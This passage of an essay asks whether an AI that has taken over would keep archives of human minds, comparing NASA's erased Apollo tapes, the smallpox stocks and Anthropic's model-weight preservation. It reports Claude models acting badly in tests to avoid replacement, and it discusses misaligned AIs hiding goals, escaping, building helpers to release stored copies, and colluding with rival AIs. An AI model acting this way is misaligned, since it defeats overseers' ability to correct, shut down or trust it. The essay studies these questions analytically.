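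The preference would also have to last as long as the archive. Gallow finds that, in many simple decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely to preserve them than to change them. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could carefully store everyone, later lose the desire to keep them, and delete the archive without any mistake in its reasoning.

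### Three archives that people have kept or lost

Greenblatt's remark about organisations is a general impression, and real archives offer a rough way to test it.

When Apollo 11 landed in 1969, the camera on the Moon sent pictures in a format that television stations couldn't broadcast. Tracking stations converted them for live television, which lost much of the detail, and recorded the original signal on telemetry tapes as a backup. Decades later, a group that included retired engineers searched for the tapes, hoping to recover better pictures. NASA concluded in a 2009 report that it had probably erased and reused them. Tape was scarce, and once the live broadcast had succeeded, the backup no longer seemed to have a purpose. NASA then paid about $230,000 to restore the moonwalk footage from recordings of the broadcast.

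NASA lost the tapes of the original pictures without anyone needing to decide they were worthless. Other missions needed tape, and apparently no one had the job of objecting. But the sealed Moon samples from the same programme had curators. An AI short of storage in the weeks after a takeover could lose its records of human minds as NASA lost the tapes, if one part of the AI needed the space and no other part was responsible for the people.

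The comparison with NASA's erased Apollo 11 tapes is limited because a tape shortage gave NASA a strong reason to reuse each reel. An archive of everyone would weigh 37 tonnes in DNA, so a spacefaring AI would gain almost nothing by reusing the material. NASA also had the broadcast version of the moonwalk, so its loss was less serious than deleting the only record of a person. The case is also famous because the tapes were lost, and nobody has counted the dull recordings that survived because no one bothered to erase them.

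The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the remaining official stocks of the virus ended up in two high-security laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. In 1996 the organisation's governing assembly recommended destroying them by June 1999. It then postponed the destruction, and in 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research without setting a new date. Debates in 2011 and 2014 also ended without a date. More than 40 years after eradication, both laboratories still had their stocks.

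Supporters of keeping the virus said that scientists needed it to develop drugs, vaccines and tests in case smallpox returned. Keeping it requires guarded laboratories and carries some risk of escape. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer named Janet Parker died of smallpox she caught at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where a laboratory was working with the virus. But scientists have also used the stocks, for example to test possible drugs against live virus. This is like storing many minds and running a few of them.

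The smallpox stocks are good evidence that people will keep something dangerous for decades because it might be useful. They are weaker evidence about an AI, because two rival governments held them and neither wanted to give up its own while the other might secretly keep some. A single AI in control of the world would have no rival to worry about. Destroying the virus is also no longer strictly irreversible. Laboratories have published its genetic sequence, and in 2018 Canadian scientists reported building a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered, but nobody could rebuild a particular person that way.

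In 2014 workers clearing out a government laboratory near Washington found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that two of them contained live virus. Nobody had chosen to keep the vials, which survived because nobody had noticed them. Such neglect would protect an archive that an AI had already made, but it would not lead the AI to make one.

The third archive holds AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It would still retire old models, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to how many it offers, while storing the weights takes only disk space.

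Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and the models might have preferences that matter morally. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly to avoid being replaced, and the company hoped kinder treatment would make this less likely. It also wanted to avoid closing off choices permanently, and said it was looking into keeping a few retired models available as that became cheaper.

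Of the three cases, this one is closest to an AI with an archive of people, because Anthropic stores every model and runs only some. The model weights already existed as files, though, so Anthropic didn't have to scan anything or delay its other work. Anthropic also made the promise in public, to customers and employees who could complain if the company broke it, while an AI that had taken over would not have to answer to anyone like that. The promise is less than a year old, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would keep it if the company were short of money.

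### Storing AIs so that people can reward them later

Before Anthropic made its promise, the forum writer mako yass (2024) argued in *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* that developers should store even AIs that turn out to be misaligned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks.) An AI that hides its real goals can try to escape and risk being caught, or it can help researchers develop ways of checking AIs, which would eventually expose it. It has little reason to help if developers delete every misaligned AI they find, but if they store it, they can reward it later, once they can judge how much it helped.

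The offer works best for an AI that could get nearly everything it wants with few resources. An AI that cared only about what its sensors showed might be content with a pleasant illusion, and one that wanted the highest score its program could record would only need someone to set the score to its maximum and leave its computer on. The AI would also have to accept being stopped, stored and restarted.

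mako yass admits that all the necessary conditions probably won't hold together, but thinks the policy is still worthwhile because storage costs almost nothing. Developers could keep several copies, correct errors every month and give the storage computers no way to send the data out.

Commenters on *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* pointed out dangers in storing misaligned AIs. An AI could build a helper that escapes and then releases the original, if the original is still on disk. A different hostile AI could promise to revive the stored ones in return for their help. Another commenter thought storage would usually make AIs prefer that humans stay in control, since humans would be the ones able to revive them, but agreed that a believable promise from a rival AI could reverse this.

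An AI could make people the same kind of offer. Before a takeover, it might promise that anyone who didn't resist would be scanned and would one day live again, and some people might accept. Scanning them would then help the AI right away, unlike an archive made for unknown future uses. But yass's argument also requires that whoever makes the promise has a reason to keep it. He thinks people would keep theirs because they enjoy monuments and strange creatures, and because other countries, and AIs that had read everything about them, could judge whether they were trustworthy. An AI that had already won would have little reason to keep its promise unless somebody else was judging it.
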